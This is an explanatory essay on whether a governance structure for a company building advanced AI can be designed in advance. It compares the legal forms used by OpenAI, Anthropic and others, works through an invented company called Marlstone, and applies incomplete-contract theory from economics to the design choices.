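# Can the best governance structure for a company building advanced AI be specified in advance?

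## The question and the legal parts of an AI company

A company's governance structure is the set of rules that determine who makes its decisions, who chooses and removes those people, what duties they have, and how the rules can change. Most founders take a standard structure from their lawyers and give it little more thought. Several companies building advanced AI have put much more effort into theirs, because they describe their purpose as benefiting humanity and want a legal structure that holds them to it.

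The stated missions of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are nearly interchangeable. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, aims to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" (*Our structure*). It defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commits itself to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that offered its shares to the public. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wants to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, the law professor Lévesque (2026) compares the three missions and points out how much the companies' legal forms differ: Google's parent is an ordinary profit-making corporation, OpenAI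 began as a charity, and Anthropic added a trust.

A company can also change the wording of its mission. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Willison (2026) compared the mission statements in the OpenAI charity's yearly tax filings. In 2016 OpenAI described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2022 filing added the word "safely", and the 2024 filing dropped both that word and the line about financial return. In a second post, Willison (2026) found a smaller change at Anthropic, whose 2021 certificate aimed at the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later became humanity's long-term benefit. Anyone designing a structure to protect a mission therefore also has to decide who may change it.

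Founders make these choices early, often before they know what they will sell. In a letter explaining a change to OpenAI's structure, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the founders "did not really know how AGI was going to get built, or used" (OpenAI, 2025). He said they had no product in mind and no business model, and did not foresee that training and running the models would take hundreds of billions of dollars. He also said that many people around the company thought AI should stay in the hands of a trusted few. Altman was arguing for a new structure, so he had a reason to emphasize this early ignorance, but the dates are consistent with his account. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and had created a for-profit subsidiary by 2019.

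Could anyone have told them in 2015 which structure to choose? An answer has to start from what was on the menu.

### What a designer can combine

Marlstone is an invented company with 100 shares and a board of five directors. Like most large American companies, it is a Delaware corporation. Petra founded it, runs it as chief executive, and sits on the board. She owns 30 shares, an investment fund owns 45, and employees own 25. Who can fire Petra?

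In the plain version, the board can fire Petra with three votes out of five. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, with or without cause. The fund and the employees together hold 70 shares, but they cannot fire Petra directly and have to elect directors who will. John Gorman, the majority shareholder of another company, tried to remove officers directly by adopting a bylaw that let shareholders do so. *Gorman v. Salamone*, a note by the law firm Hodgson Russ, explains that a Delaware court struck down the bylaw in 2015 because it would have kept directors from performing one of their most important functions. Shareholders can have that power only if the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, expressly grants it. Petra would keep her board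 seat after losing her job because Delaware directors cannot remove one another, a rule that Mondaq's *Removal of directors of a Delaware corporation* explains through a 2010 ruling.

In practice, startup governance favors investors from the beginning. The law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) write in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that venture capital firms usually take board seats along with preferred shares, which carry extra privileges, and use those seats to influence who runs the company.

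Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders. In an ordinary company, only the shareholders can elect directors, remove them or sue them. Anthropic started from this fact when it announced its trust. It argued that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its conduct affects them, but the general public has no contract with it and nothing to bargain with. The more a product affects outsiders, the worse this arrangement serves them, and Anthropic thought AI might affect outsiders more than anything before it. This explains the interest in the other legal parts, which change either who can hold the board accountable or what the board may consider.

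Each share class has its own votes and its own claim on the money, so a designer can separate the two. If Petra's 30 shares carry ten votes each, she has 300 of the 370 votes, about 81%. The directors can still fire her, but she can then vote them out and elect a board that rehires her. Many founders now use this structure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Anthropic has five classes. One is a single share, which the seven co-founders hold through their own company. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no claim on profits. Another class, mainly for business partners such as Amazon and Google, has a claim on profits and almost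 no vote.

If Marlstone became a public benefit corporation (PBC), the same people could fire Petra, but for more reasons. A PBC is a profit-making company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's certificate. If Petra insisted on releasing a profitable but dangerous product, the directors could fire her over the danger and defend that as part of their job.

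PBC directors owe outsiders no duty on account of the public benefit. Lévesque quotes a line from OpenAI's charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but no member of the public could use the PBC statute to enforce it. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and only if they together hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic closed its public offering on 20 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), and Lichtenberg's figures imply roughly 17 billion shares in all, so 2% would be worth about $28 billion. Because the company is now listed, shareholders need only $2 million worth, or about 24,000 shares.

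A plaintiff who gets that far faces a test that favors directors. Directors satisfy their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested, and not so bad that nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A Delaware court ruled on PBC directors' duties for the first time in July 2026, in a dispute over a financing that could raise two investors' stake in a company from about 25% to nearly 85%. Directors of an ordinary company who sell control of it must seek the best value for shareholders. The court held that PBC directors must instead balance shareholders' interests with other interests, and it dismissed the claims. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that PBC boards should have significant protection and flexibility. (Simmerman also helped Anthropic design its trust.) The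 shareholders mainly complained that the directors had not properly tested the market for a better deal, so the ruling shows that a PBC board has room to disappoint its shareholders, but not that anyone can make the board serve the public.

A designer who wants the mission always to come first has to write that in separately. Under its operating agreement, OpenAI's earlier for-profit company had a duty to the mission that would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", as Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out. The public benefit corporation that replaced it in 2025 puts the mission first only in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

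A charity has no owners. Its directors owe their duty to its purpose and to the public that purpose serves, and they commonly choose their own successors. Suppose a charity has the right to appoint and replace all five of Marlstone's directors. If the board will not fire Petra, the charity can replace the directors with ones who will, even if the holders of all 100 shares want her to stay. OpenAI works roughly this way. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the whole board of the business and can replace directors at any time, though a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove some of them.

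A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, so policing them falls mainly to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. The attorney general cannot fire Petra, but can act against the charity's directors if they appoint, or fail to remove, Marlstone directors who undermine the mission. The office can therefore influence the business only as far as the charity controls it. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the business. Not For Private Gain argued that under this plan the attorneys general of California and Delaware would have lost their oversight of the company, and only shareholders could have acted if it grossly disregarded the mission.

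A purpose trust can play a similar role. It serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries, and its trustees can hold a special class of shares. If Marlstone's trust holds one share that elects three of the company's five directors, those three can fire Petra, though the trustees cannot do so themselves. Petra cannot use her 300 votes to remove the three directors without cause, because the Delaware Code gives that power only to the class of shares that elected them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust uses this kind of arrangement and has the power to elect a majority of the company's board.

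### Three kinds of oracle

A designer can combine these parts. Votes can be equal or weighted, the company can be ordinary or a PBC, and shareholders, a trust or a charity can choose most of the board. These choices allow twelve versions of Marlstone, even before the founders set any numbers. Suppose the founders could ask an "oracle" which to pick, meaning an imagined source that could state the best structure and that people could trust to do so. Three rather different things might fill this role.

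For a perfect expert, knowing company law would be the easy part. The expert would also have to foresee whether the fund will press for an early release in year six, whether the trustees will read what the company sends them, and how a product nobody has thought of yet will affect people who never bought it. Holden Karnofsky, a funder of AI safety work, was looking for something like this expertise when he asked in 2022 what ideal governance would look like. The expert would also have to be honest, since one on the fund's payroll might know the right structure and recommend another.

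Petra prefers ten-vote shares, and the fund prefers board seats. A court or public body with no stake in Marlstone could choose between their proposals impartially, though it might know no more about the future than they do.

An advanced AI system would need more foresight than any human expert, and it would have to be impartial, serving neither its own interests nor its maker's. Its impartiality would need closer scrutiny than its foresight, because the most likely candidates would be built by the companies whose control is in question.

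### Best, better and acceptable

Even an oracle with complete knowledge and no stake would need a standard to judge by. Suppose Marlstone under Petra's control would score 8 for its shareholders and 4 for the public, and Marlstone under a trust would score 5 and 6. If both groups count equally, Petra's version wins 12 to 11. If the public counts double, the trust wins 17 to 16, even though the facts about Marlstone are the same. Delaware's PBC statute requires directors to balance the interests but doesn't set the weights.

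A governance structure is the best only if no other possible structure, including those nobody has invented, is better on a measure that somebody has to choose. Calling a structure "better than the alternatives" requires comparing it only with the other structures under consideration. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this weaker kind of claim about a model in which ventures open to international investors develop AGI under government rules, which he tentatively finds "relatively attractive" next to other models. A proof that nobody can identify the best structure would not refute such a claim.

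Whether a structure is "acceptable to those affected" depends on their consent, which may have nothing to do with its quality. People may reject a good structure that others imposed on them and tolerate a mediocre one in which they had a say. Much then depends on who counts as affected. Anthropic warned buyers of its public shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that comes to a shareholder vote, in a passage Lichtenberg quotes. Investors still bought 1.127 billion of those shares, which is about as clear a sign of acceptance as a market can give. Nobody asked the rest of humanity, and none of the legal parts described above provides a way to do so, though the closest is an attorney general, who answers to the voters of one state.

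## The view that experts could design the structure beforehand

Nobody can foresee everything that will happen to Marlstone, but its founders might do well enough with help from someone who had studied the problem for years. In 2022 Karnofsky wrote in *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)* that he knew of no such person. He had spoken with the heads of "more than 3" organizations that found no ordinary company structure satisfactory. Shareholder control seemed wrong because their decisions might affect all of society. But they could hardly set themselves up like governments, because they were small, little known and needed to move fast. His example was an AI company that might produce a normal commercial product or might change the world permanently.

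Karnofsky considered the options for such a company and disliked all of them. Ordinary shares would give investors control over its decisions. A nonprofit would struggle to raise money, and he thought the form was strange because a bare majority of a rather random group of donors and advisers can do anything it likes, without answering to voters or shareholders. Founders who keep control through their shares are more or less dictators. Giving everyone in the world a vote works badly while hardly anyone has heard of the company.

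He had seen founders instead take a common structure, make a few changes and hope to work out the rest later. He thought they were right to do so, given how little help anyone could offer them. The approach still made him nervous, because a redesign gets harder with every new group that has a stake in the company, and any change has to follow the rules the founders first picked.

The specialist he wished for would have read all the literature on the options and written much of it, and could take founders through the pros and cons for their particular needs. This is a more modest role than foreseeing the best structure. The founders would set the goals, and the specialist would know which arrangements exist and how each tends to go wrong.

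Karnofsky also described the research that could produce such a person. Some of it would be brainstorming about unusual rules, such as choosing decision-makers by lot, or requiring a bigger majority each time someone seeks another term. Some would be theory in the style of economics, in which a researcher assumes who votes, what they know and what counts as serving their interests, and works out which rules then give the best result. He knew of work like this on voting methods, but not on whether, say, a constitution should need a simple majority, two thirds or full consensus to amend. He also wanted case histories of odd structures, down to co-ops and group houses, and expected plain reports of what went wrong to be more useful than statistics about boards and profits. (At 13 he helped write a constitution for his lunch table. As he remembers it, a near-dictator took over each day.)

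He acknowledged that much of governance depends on who is in charge and their habits, and that a structure can become quite different from what its documents describe. But he thought the formal rules also shape how that informal power works, so a designer can still influence how the company is governed.

### What a specialist could now read

Some of the missing literature has since appeared. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), comes closest to the manual Karnofsky had in mind, though it covers only one part of a company. The paper defines an ethics board as a group that exists to promote ethical behavior in an organization, usually alongside the board of directors. It divides the board's design into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal form, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and its resources. For each choice,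 it lists the options and considers which would reduce the risks from AI.

On legal form, they find that a committee inside the company learns more about what the company is doing than an outside body does, but management can disband it, and its members may suffer for giving unwelcome advice. An outside body can bind the company through a contract, though few companies are likely to agree to one. The only ethics board they found with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board several years ahead through a purpose trust, so the company cannot use the next payment as leverage.

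Schuett and colleagues draw on two failures in their advice on members and powers. Google closed an eight-person advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over the people it had appointed. Schuett and colleagues therefore suggest that a separate committee with enough time and expertise should choose the first members, and that nobody should be able to remove a member over the substance of a decision. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of Axon's ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board.

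They conclude that most of the choices depend on the company, and they do not recommend one design. They think an ethics board is best thought of as an extra layer of defense. Their evidence is a handful of boards and careful reasoning, and they did not measure whether any board prevented harm. They also leave open who would oversee a really powerful ethics board. They tentatively suggest a "meta oversight board", but someone would then have to oversee that board too.

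The legal scholar Weiss is much less hopeful in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026). Weiss uses "aligned structuring" for designs, pioneered by OpenAI and Anthropic, that divide a startup's control and profits so that the public interest comes before profit. Such a design must change decisions that would otherwise neglect safety or ethics, and it must not drive away so much money and talent that society loses more than it gains. Weiss thinks the best-known designs struggle with both requirements.

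Investors and suppliers have leverage that the charter doesn't mention. A company that depends on them for cash or computing power may have to listen to them, and even public-spirited directors might give in if the company would otherwise fail. Outside directors can also be honest and still miss a danger that a founder would have spotted.

Weiss is also doubtful about caps on investors' profits, which OpenAI used to have. A cap has little effect on a large technology company that invested to get early access to the models. It could even backfire, because holding back a product for safety reasons often means giving up money now for a more valuable company later, and an investor whose gains are capped has less reason to wait. Directors of ordinary companies can already take safety seriously without a special legal form, if they can plausibly connect it to long-term shareholder value. Weiss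 advises policymakers to look at who actually holds power in each company before relying on its structure. Weiss argues from corporate theory and from how startups raise money, and doesn't measure results either.

Fan and Nguyen compared OpenAI and Anthropic with xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation with himself as the only director. Instead of more experimenting with governance structures, they want state law to require every AI startup to have a board safety committee of three independent directors who are experts in AI safety. The committee, modeled on the audit committee of a listed company, would recommend rules for the company and require regular audits.

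Their evidence is the conflicts of interest and turnover they found on these companies' boards, and the departure of leading safety researchers from OpenAI in 2024. The committee seems a weak remedy for these problems. OpenAI's board already had three independent directors when it fired Altman in November 2023, and by Fan and Nguyen's own account, pressure from investors and employees brought him back within days. They also object that several overseers at OpenAI and Anthropic had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, but a committee of AI safety experts would probably recruit from much the same group.

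A founder who read all three works would come away with a checklist, a warning and a proposed law. The works agree much more about what goes wrong, which may be more useful for a specialist to know. All three raise the concern that the people who are supposed to restrain a company depend on it for information, and that whoever controls the money can put pressure on them.

### Prizes, attacks and trials

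A specialist working alone would have blind spots. One proposal to address this is to hold prize competitions for complete charters, have other people try to find flaws in the drafts, and have organizations with little at stake operate under the charters that withstand this scrutiny before an AI company adopts one.

Parts of this have precedents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, invited plans for controlling AGI. Its *Call for proposed designs for global institutions governing AI* required entrants to explain how their mechanism would keep humanity safe in a particular future, such as one with a single AGI project or several. The institute also ran a hackathon for new institutions, giving $10,000 to the winners and $5,000 to each of two runners-up. Neither contest was about company charters. One response to Karnofsky's essay was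 also a prize entry. *cause exploration governance design and formation* proposed using theory and experiments to design better governance for public and private bodies. Its author put it together in a day and thought the task more tractable than it first looks.

Anthropic's first financing documents, in 2021, contained an early version of the trust, which did not appoint a director until 2023. According to Fan and Nguyen, the company used the time in between to "red-team" the legal structure, looking for ways to defeat it, and to think about who the trustees should be.

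The trials are the weakest part of the proposal. A housing co-op that adopted the charter would soon discover that the quorum was too high or that two clauses conflicted, but it would not learn whether the charter holds up when an investor offers ten billion dollars to ignore the safety panel. Attackers competing for a prize come closer to that pressure, though they have far less money than a real investor. In the online discussion of *institution design for exponential technology*, one participant concluded from another's attempted design that perfect institutions are unlikely on the first try, even for something as dangerous as AGI. If so, it makes sense to make the first few attempts where mistakes would do little harm.

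### From one goal to a set of clauses

Suppose Marlstone's founders ask the specialist only to ensure that investors cannot force an unsafe release. The specialist would first ask how the investment fund, which holds 45 of the 100 shares, could force one.

The fund could replace the board because, with one vote per share, it needs only six of the employees' 25 votes for a majority. The charter therefore gives the purpose trust three of the five directors. This blocks the fund's most direct way to control the board, but somebody now has to choose the trustees, and a trustee whom the fund recommended could be as useful to it as a director.

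The trust's three directors might still approve a release they don't understand, so the next clause creates a safety panel with seven members. The panel's power depends on how its voting rule is worded. If a release needs five votes in favor, any three doubters can stop it, but if a veto needs five votes, any three members who side with the fund can let the release through. Schuett and colleagues warn that high voting thresholds may bias a board toward inaction, which under the veto rule would allow the release to go ahead.

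Marlstone's clause has to require the panel's consent to a release, because telling the panel is not enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic a score of 75% for having an oversight body outside its board. It quoted a rule from the company's safety policy that executives who decided to deploy a model had to share the decision with the board and the trust before going ahead. That rule gives the trust notice but does not require its consent.

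The founders also have to say what "unsafe" means. They could list tests that a model must pass, but the tests would suit the models that existed when they wrote the list. Or they could write "unacceptable risk" and let the panel interpret it, but then the decision would depend mostly on whom they chose for the panel.

For its decisions to bind the company, the panel should be a separate legal body that has a contract with the company. Schuett and colleagues point out that even then the panel cannot make the company obey, and that the worst legal consequence of ignoring it is liability under the contract. If an early release would earn Marlstone $500 million and the penalty is $100 million, the fund will argue for releasing early and paying the penalty. To set a penalty high enough to prevent this, somebody has to guess, perhaps years ahead, what a release will be worth.

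The contract also has to specify whether the directors can overrule the panel. Schuett and colleagues mention the option of letting them do so with the same majority the panel had. Five votes out of seven is 71%, so four of Marlstone's five directors would have to agree. Even if the fund filled both of the seats that the trust doesn't control, it would need to win over two of the trust's directors.

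Marlstone can fund the panel several years ahead, as Meta did, but protecting the company's own finances is harder. Fan and Nguyen report that the terms of OpenAI's 2024 fundraising let investors take their money back or change the valuation if the company did not restructure within two years. Marlstone's charter can forbid any deal that lets investors recall money over a delayed release, but it can't make the fund invest again next year. The specialist would suggest a cash reserve, and the founders would have to decide whether it should cover six months of costs or two years, knowing that their competitors are spending such money on chips. A shareholder that also supplies computing power, as Amazon does for Anthropic, would need a separate clause.

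Finally, the fund must not be able to delete these provisions. A two-thirds threshold for amendments is too low, because the fund has 70 votes together with the employees and 75 together with Petra. If the charter requires 80, no two of the three groups can change it without votes from the third, but the founders will also need 80 votes to fix a clause that turns out to be a mistake.

The result is still what economists call an incomplete contract, one that does not say what to do in every situation. But the founders started by asking which structure to choose, and now they have to decide how large a cash reserve to keep and whom to name as trustees. People can debate those questions sensibly, which is most of what Karnofsky wanted from his specialist.

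### Designing from very few cases

An obvious objection to this view is that hardly any companies like this have existed. Weiss has two main examples, and Fan and Nguyen have three. Schuett and colleagues compare the sizes of five ethics boards, two of which belonged to Axon. With so few cases, nobody can tell what effect each clause had. OpenAI's board may have had to take Altman back because a nonprofit controlled the company, because the board was small, or because the employees believed Microsoft would hire them all, and a single episode isn't enough to separate these explanations. Research on foundation-owned companies covers many more cases, but few of those companies are much like an AI developer.

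Supporters of advance design can reply that their design only has to be better than the default. A company needs some structure on its first day, and waiting for better evidence means accepting the standard one, which nobody designed with AGI in mind. Some faults are also clear without a large sample. For example, a safety panel is weaker if management can dissolve it or stop paying it.

This reply works well for single repairs. It is less convincing for a whole structure because of Weiss's second test, which is that investors know the default and will put money into it. Marlstone's new charter handles forced releases much better than the default does, at least on paper. But the fund might not have bought its 45 shares if it had read that charter first, and Petra might not find that out until she tried to sell them.

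## The view that nobody can foresee which structure will be best

Some economists would expect even Karnofsky's ideal specialist to be unable to identify the best structure in advance, because which structure is best depends on events that nobody can describe yet. On this view, the specialist could spend years adding clauses to Marlstone's charter, which now has a trust, a safety panel and a cash reserve, and still have the same problem.

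Their argument comes from the theory of incomplete contracts, which developed in the 1980s to explain why one company would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. In his survey *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) lists the usual reasons why agreements leave gaps. People can't foresee everything that may happen. Even if they could, there might be too many possibilities to write down. And a clause is useless if a court can't check whether its conditions have been met. Marlstone has all of these problems. Its founders can't write rules for a product nobody has thought of, and its employees might all know that a model was released too early without being able to prove it to a judge.

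Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, explain why the writing alone can cost so much. Different futures may require decisions about entirely different things, so the parties need separate instructions for each future. If Marlstone faced 1,000 possible futures with 20 decisions in each, its lawyers would have to draft 20,000 instructions in advance, but the company would use only 20 of them, which would be easy to write once the future arrived.

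Until then, somebody must have the right to decide what the agreement leaves open. In Grossman and Hart's example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. The book sells well and the publisher wants more, but the contract doesn't provide for another print run. The printer decides whether to do one because it owns the press. Economists call this a residual control right, and Grossman and Hart define ownership as having such rights. A company's shareholders hold them as a group and delegate them to the board. Marlstone's board therefore decides whatever the charter leaves open, which may include most of what will matter.

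Who holds these rights also affects what people do beforehand. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) imagine a chef on a yacht who could spend 100 learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to one rich passenger. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both the skipper and the passenger. An even three-way split gives the chef 80, which is less than the training cost, so the chef doesn't train. If the passenger owns the yacht, the chef only has to bargain with the passenger, because the skipper is easy to replace. The chef then expects 120, which is enough to make the training worthwhile.

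Marlstone's safety researchers are in the same position as the chef if they spend two years building tests that work only on Marlstone's models. Hart and Moore see an owner's essential power as the power to exclude other people from the asset. Researchers who expect the fund to shut them out of the models have less reason to start building the tests. Hart and Moore also distinguish control from a claim on profits, which an investor can get by contract without owning anything. The Anthropic founders' single share carries control and almost no claim on profits.

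### Two futures and two structures

Suppose Marlstone's founders must choose between issuing ordinary shares and strictly limiting investors by capping their profits and giving them no say over releases. They can imagine two futures, one in which Marlstone becomes the single dominant AI project and one in which it is among many rivals. (OpenAI said it dropped its profit cap because its outlook had changed from the first to the second.) The scores below are invented and show, out of 10, how well each structure would serve the mission.

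| | One dominant project | Many rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limits on investors | 9 | 2 |
| Ordinary shares | 3 | 6 |

If Marlstone is dominant, it can turn investors away, and profit limits keep the remaining ones from rushing it. This combination scores 9 rather than 10 because, as Weiss points out, investors whose profits are capped can still make money through commercial deals between the startup and their other companies. If Marlstone has many rivals, the limits drive away investment and staff, it falls behind, and its caution protects hardly anyone. With ordinary shares, it stays near the front and has some influence on how its rivals behave. But if it dominates with ordinary shares, little prevents its investors from putting profit first.

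Let *p* be the probability of one dominant project. The expected scores are:

- Strict limits: 9*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 7*p*
- Ordinary shares: 3*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 3*p*

They are equal when 10*p* = 4, so the best choice flips at a probability of 40%. A founder who puts the chance of dominance at 30% should choose ordinary shares, which score 5.1 against 4.1. A founder who puts it at 50% should choose strict limits, by 5.5 to 4.5. These two founders agree about the mission and about every number in the table, and they should still choose opposite structures. (If they also disagreed about values, each would need a different table.)

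The flipping point also depends on the scores. If strict limits did less damage among many rivals and scored 4 there, the founders should choose them whenever dominance was more than 25% likely. An expert would therefore have to know both the odds and the effects of each structure in a world that doesn't exist yet. Even then, the problem would be harder than the table suggests, because the founders might face a third future that none of them has thought of.

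### Why the choice still matters

The choice of structure still matters even if nobody can foresee which will be best. At 90%, the founders should choose strict limits, which average 8.3 against 3.3, and they don't need a precise forecast to see that. Even at 40%, where the averages are equal, their choice will lead to either a good result or a bad one. Some structures score worse in both columns, such as one that lets management dissolve its safety panel.

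The theory itself implies that it matters who has control. Grossman and Hart show that if the decisions left open matter a great deal to one side and hardly at all to the other, the first side should make them. If they matter to both, every arrangement discourages someone from investing effort or money, and the best one does the least damage.

Their model also assumes easier conditions than Marlstone faces. In it, the two sides always strike an efficient deal once the future is known, and control affects only how they divide the gains and what they were willing to invest earlier. The deal is efficient because everyone with a stake takes part in the bargaining, but in Marlstone's case the people whom an unsafe product might harm do not.

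Private prisons are a closer comparison. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes work with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny on the contracts that American governments sign with prison companies. These contracts cover food, hygiene, health care and education in detail but leave a lot open about the use of force and the quality of the guards. A company can save money by hiring unqualified guards without breaking its contract. Hart and his colleagues cite some evidence that private prisons are more violent. They think private companies are a fine choice for collecting garbage but a poor one for running maximum-security prisons, where preventing violence matters most. By the same reasoning, a company whose products could do serious harm should be especially careful about who decides the matters its charter leaves open.

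Marlstone's founders could also let somebody pick the structure after seeing which future has arrived. If that person always picks well, Marlstone scores 9 under dominance and 6 among rivals. If the chance of dominance is 40%, the average is 7.2, compared with 4.8 for either structure fixed in advance. The less the founders know, the more they gain by choosing a good decision-maker, so that choice is more urgent than guessing *p*.

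### The objection from Maskin and Tirole

In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole doubt that unforeseen events explain as much as this theory requires. They point out that the standard models assume people can't describe future events but can still work out how much they stand to gain or lose. Such people could write a contract about the gains and losses and fill in the physical details later.

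In a simple case, a seller agrees to deliver one item before anyone knows which item the buyer will need. When the time comes, the seller will describe an item, and the buyer will either take it at a fixed price or refuse it and pay nothing. The seller therefore has every reason to offer the right item, even though the contract doesn't describe it. Marlstone's founders might likewise agree to take whichever option turns out to score 9 instead of 3, and leave the parties to identify it later.

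The parties might lie about what an option is worth to them, so the contract has to make lying expensive. Hart explains one way to do this with a coal mine that supplies a power plant. If the mine's manager says her cost is 100, the plant can challenge her and claim that it is really 60. She immediately pays a large fine to a third party, and then has to say whether she would supply the coal for 80. If her cost is 60, she gains 20 by agreeing, which exposes the lie, and the plant collects the fine. If her cost is 100, she refuses, and the plant pays a fine for the false challenge. Both can work this out beforehand, so she tells the truth and nobody pays a fine.

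Maskin and Tirole prove that, under certain conditions, a contract of this general kind gives the parties the same payoffs as one that described every event in advance. If AI founders met those conditions, not knowing the future would be a much weaker excuse for leaving gaps in their contracts.

To specify the best structure in advance, founders would have to be able to attach probabilities to their own payoffs. AI founders are willing to forecast. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, finds that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both disclaimed the role of prophet in 2024 essays and then made sweeping predictions. But OpenAI's founders, by Altman's account, foresaw neither their business model nor their costs. Founders in that position have misjudged the payoffs as well as the events, so the contract they write may be a bad one even if it is the best one given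 their beliefs.

A deeper problem is that the theorem covers only the payoffs of the people who sign the contract, who reveal what an outcome is worth by making claims and challenging each other's. The mission is supposed to benefit everyone else, but humanity can't announce its score or challenge the fund's. A trust could do so on humanity's behalf, but its challenges would reveal what the trustees want, which matches what humanity wants only if the founders chose the trustees well.

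The theorem also assumes that both sides see what has happened by the time they must act, and that a court can check which actions are possible. The court's part seems manageable, since a judge could establish that Marlstone was able to delay a release by three months. The parties' part is harder. Marlstone's managers would know far more than the trustees about a new model, and some of the harm might appear only years after the release. (Maskin and Tirole suspect that the result would survive if one side knew more than the other, but they don't prove it.)

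Both sides may know a fact and still have no reason to reveal it. Maskin and Tirole describe a worker whose product comes out blue after hard work and red after slacking. Nobody cares about the color, but a contract that tied pay to it would reward effort perfectly. If nobody thought of colors beforehand, the parties can't recover the information later, because the color doesn't change what either of them wants. Suppose Marlstone's staff skipped a safety test on a model that the company has since withdrawn. If the skipped test no longer affects anyone's preferences about what to do next, a contract about payoffs gives nobody a reason to reveal it. The founders therefore have to describe careful testing in advance if they want to reward it.

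Finally, the fines work only if the two sides can't quietly agree to cancel them. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) had already raised this difficulty about clauses for revising a deal. Maskin and Tirole think that rational people could prevent such agreements by registering the contract publicly and adding a rule that anyone who produces evidence of a second, secret contract collects a large penalty from the other side, which gives each a reason to inform on the other. If the parties dislike risk even slightly, fines whose size depends on a lottery can also work in many cases.

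Tirole presents this dispute as a dialogue between two economists. One doubts that courts would block a new deal that makes everybody better off, and the other replies that courts also send people to jail when it does no good after the fact. Segal's *Complexity and Renegotiation* (1999) shows why the answer matters. In its model, only one of many possible future trades will turn out to be worthwhile, and the parties can't rule out renegotiation. As the number of possible trades grows, even the best contract ends up doing no better than leaving the matter open. Hart and Moore also defended the idea of incomplete contracts in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999).

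AI companies look much more like Segal's case. Marlstone will need new money every year or two from investors who never signed the original contract, and each funding round is a chance to renegotiate. A ban on second contracts would somehow have to block the rounds that undo the mission while allowing the rest.

Hart is uncomfortable with the assumptions he and Moore needed for their defense. His main reply to Maskin and Tirole is that, eighteen years after their paper, he knew of nobody who had used such a contract. He concludes that people are less rational than the theory assumes, and he changed his research accordingly. Maskin and Tirole never claimed that anyone should use their mechanisms as written, and they also want a better theory of limited rationality. A VoxEU article on Hart's work agrees with them on the important point that many real contracts provide for mediators or set out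 how to settle later disputes. These provisions are a rough way of finding out what an outcome is worth once it has happened.

The objection changes the argument from missing knowledge, because being unable to describe the future isn't enough to make planning hopeless. A right to challenge, with a penalty for false challenges, may be more useful to Marlstone than more predictions. But the founders don't meet several of the conditions the objection depends on, and however rational they were, it would still be a problem that the public isn't a party to the contract.

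### The price of leaving things open

Whoever picks Marlstone's structure later may not pick the one that serves the mission. Investors who want the limits on them lifted will ask whoever has the power to lift them. Grossman and Hart identified the underlying problem, which is that an owner can't promise to use residual rights only when it would help. The parties would have to describe those occasions in advance, and residual rights exist because they couldn't do that.

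Founders can use the two-futures table to estimate roughly how sure they must be of a decision-maker's loyalty before leaving the choice of structure open. Suppose a loyal decision-maker picks the better structure in each future, while a disloyal one always picks ordinary shares. If the founders think dominance is 70% likely, fixing strict limits now scores 6.9. Leaving the choice open scores 8.1 with a loyal decision-maker and 3.9 with a disloyal one, so the founders should leave it open only if they are at least 71% sure of the person's loyalty. That threshold falls to 33% if they have little idea what is coming and put dominance at 50%, and rises to 93% if they are fairly confident and put it at 90%.

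These figures assume that the worst a disloyal person can do is choose ordinary shares. If that person could abandon the mission and score zero in both futures, the founders in the 50% case would need to be 73% sure instead of 33%, so limits on a decision-maker's power can matter as much as their character.

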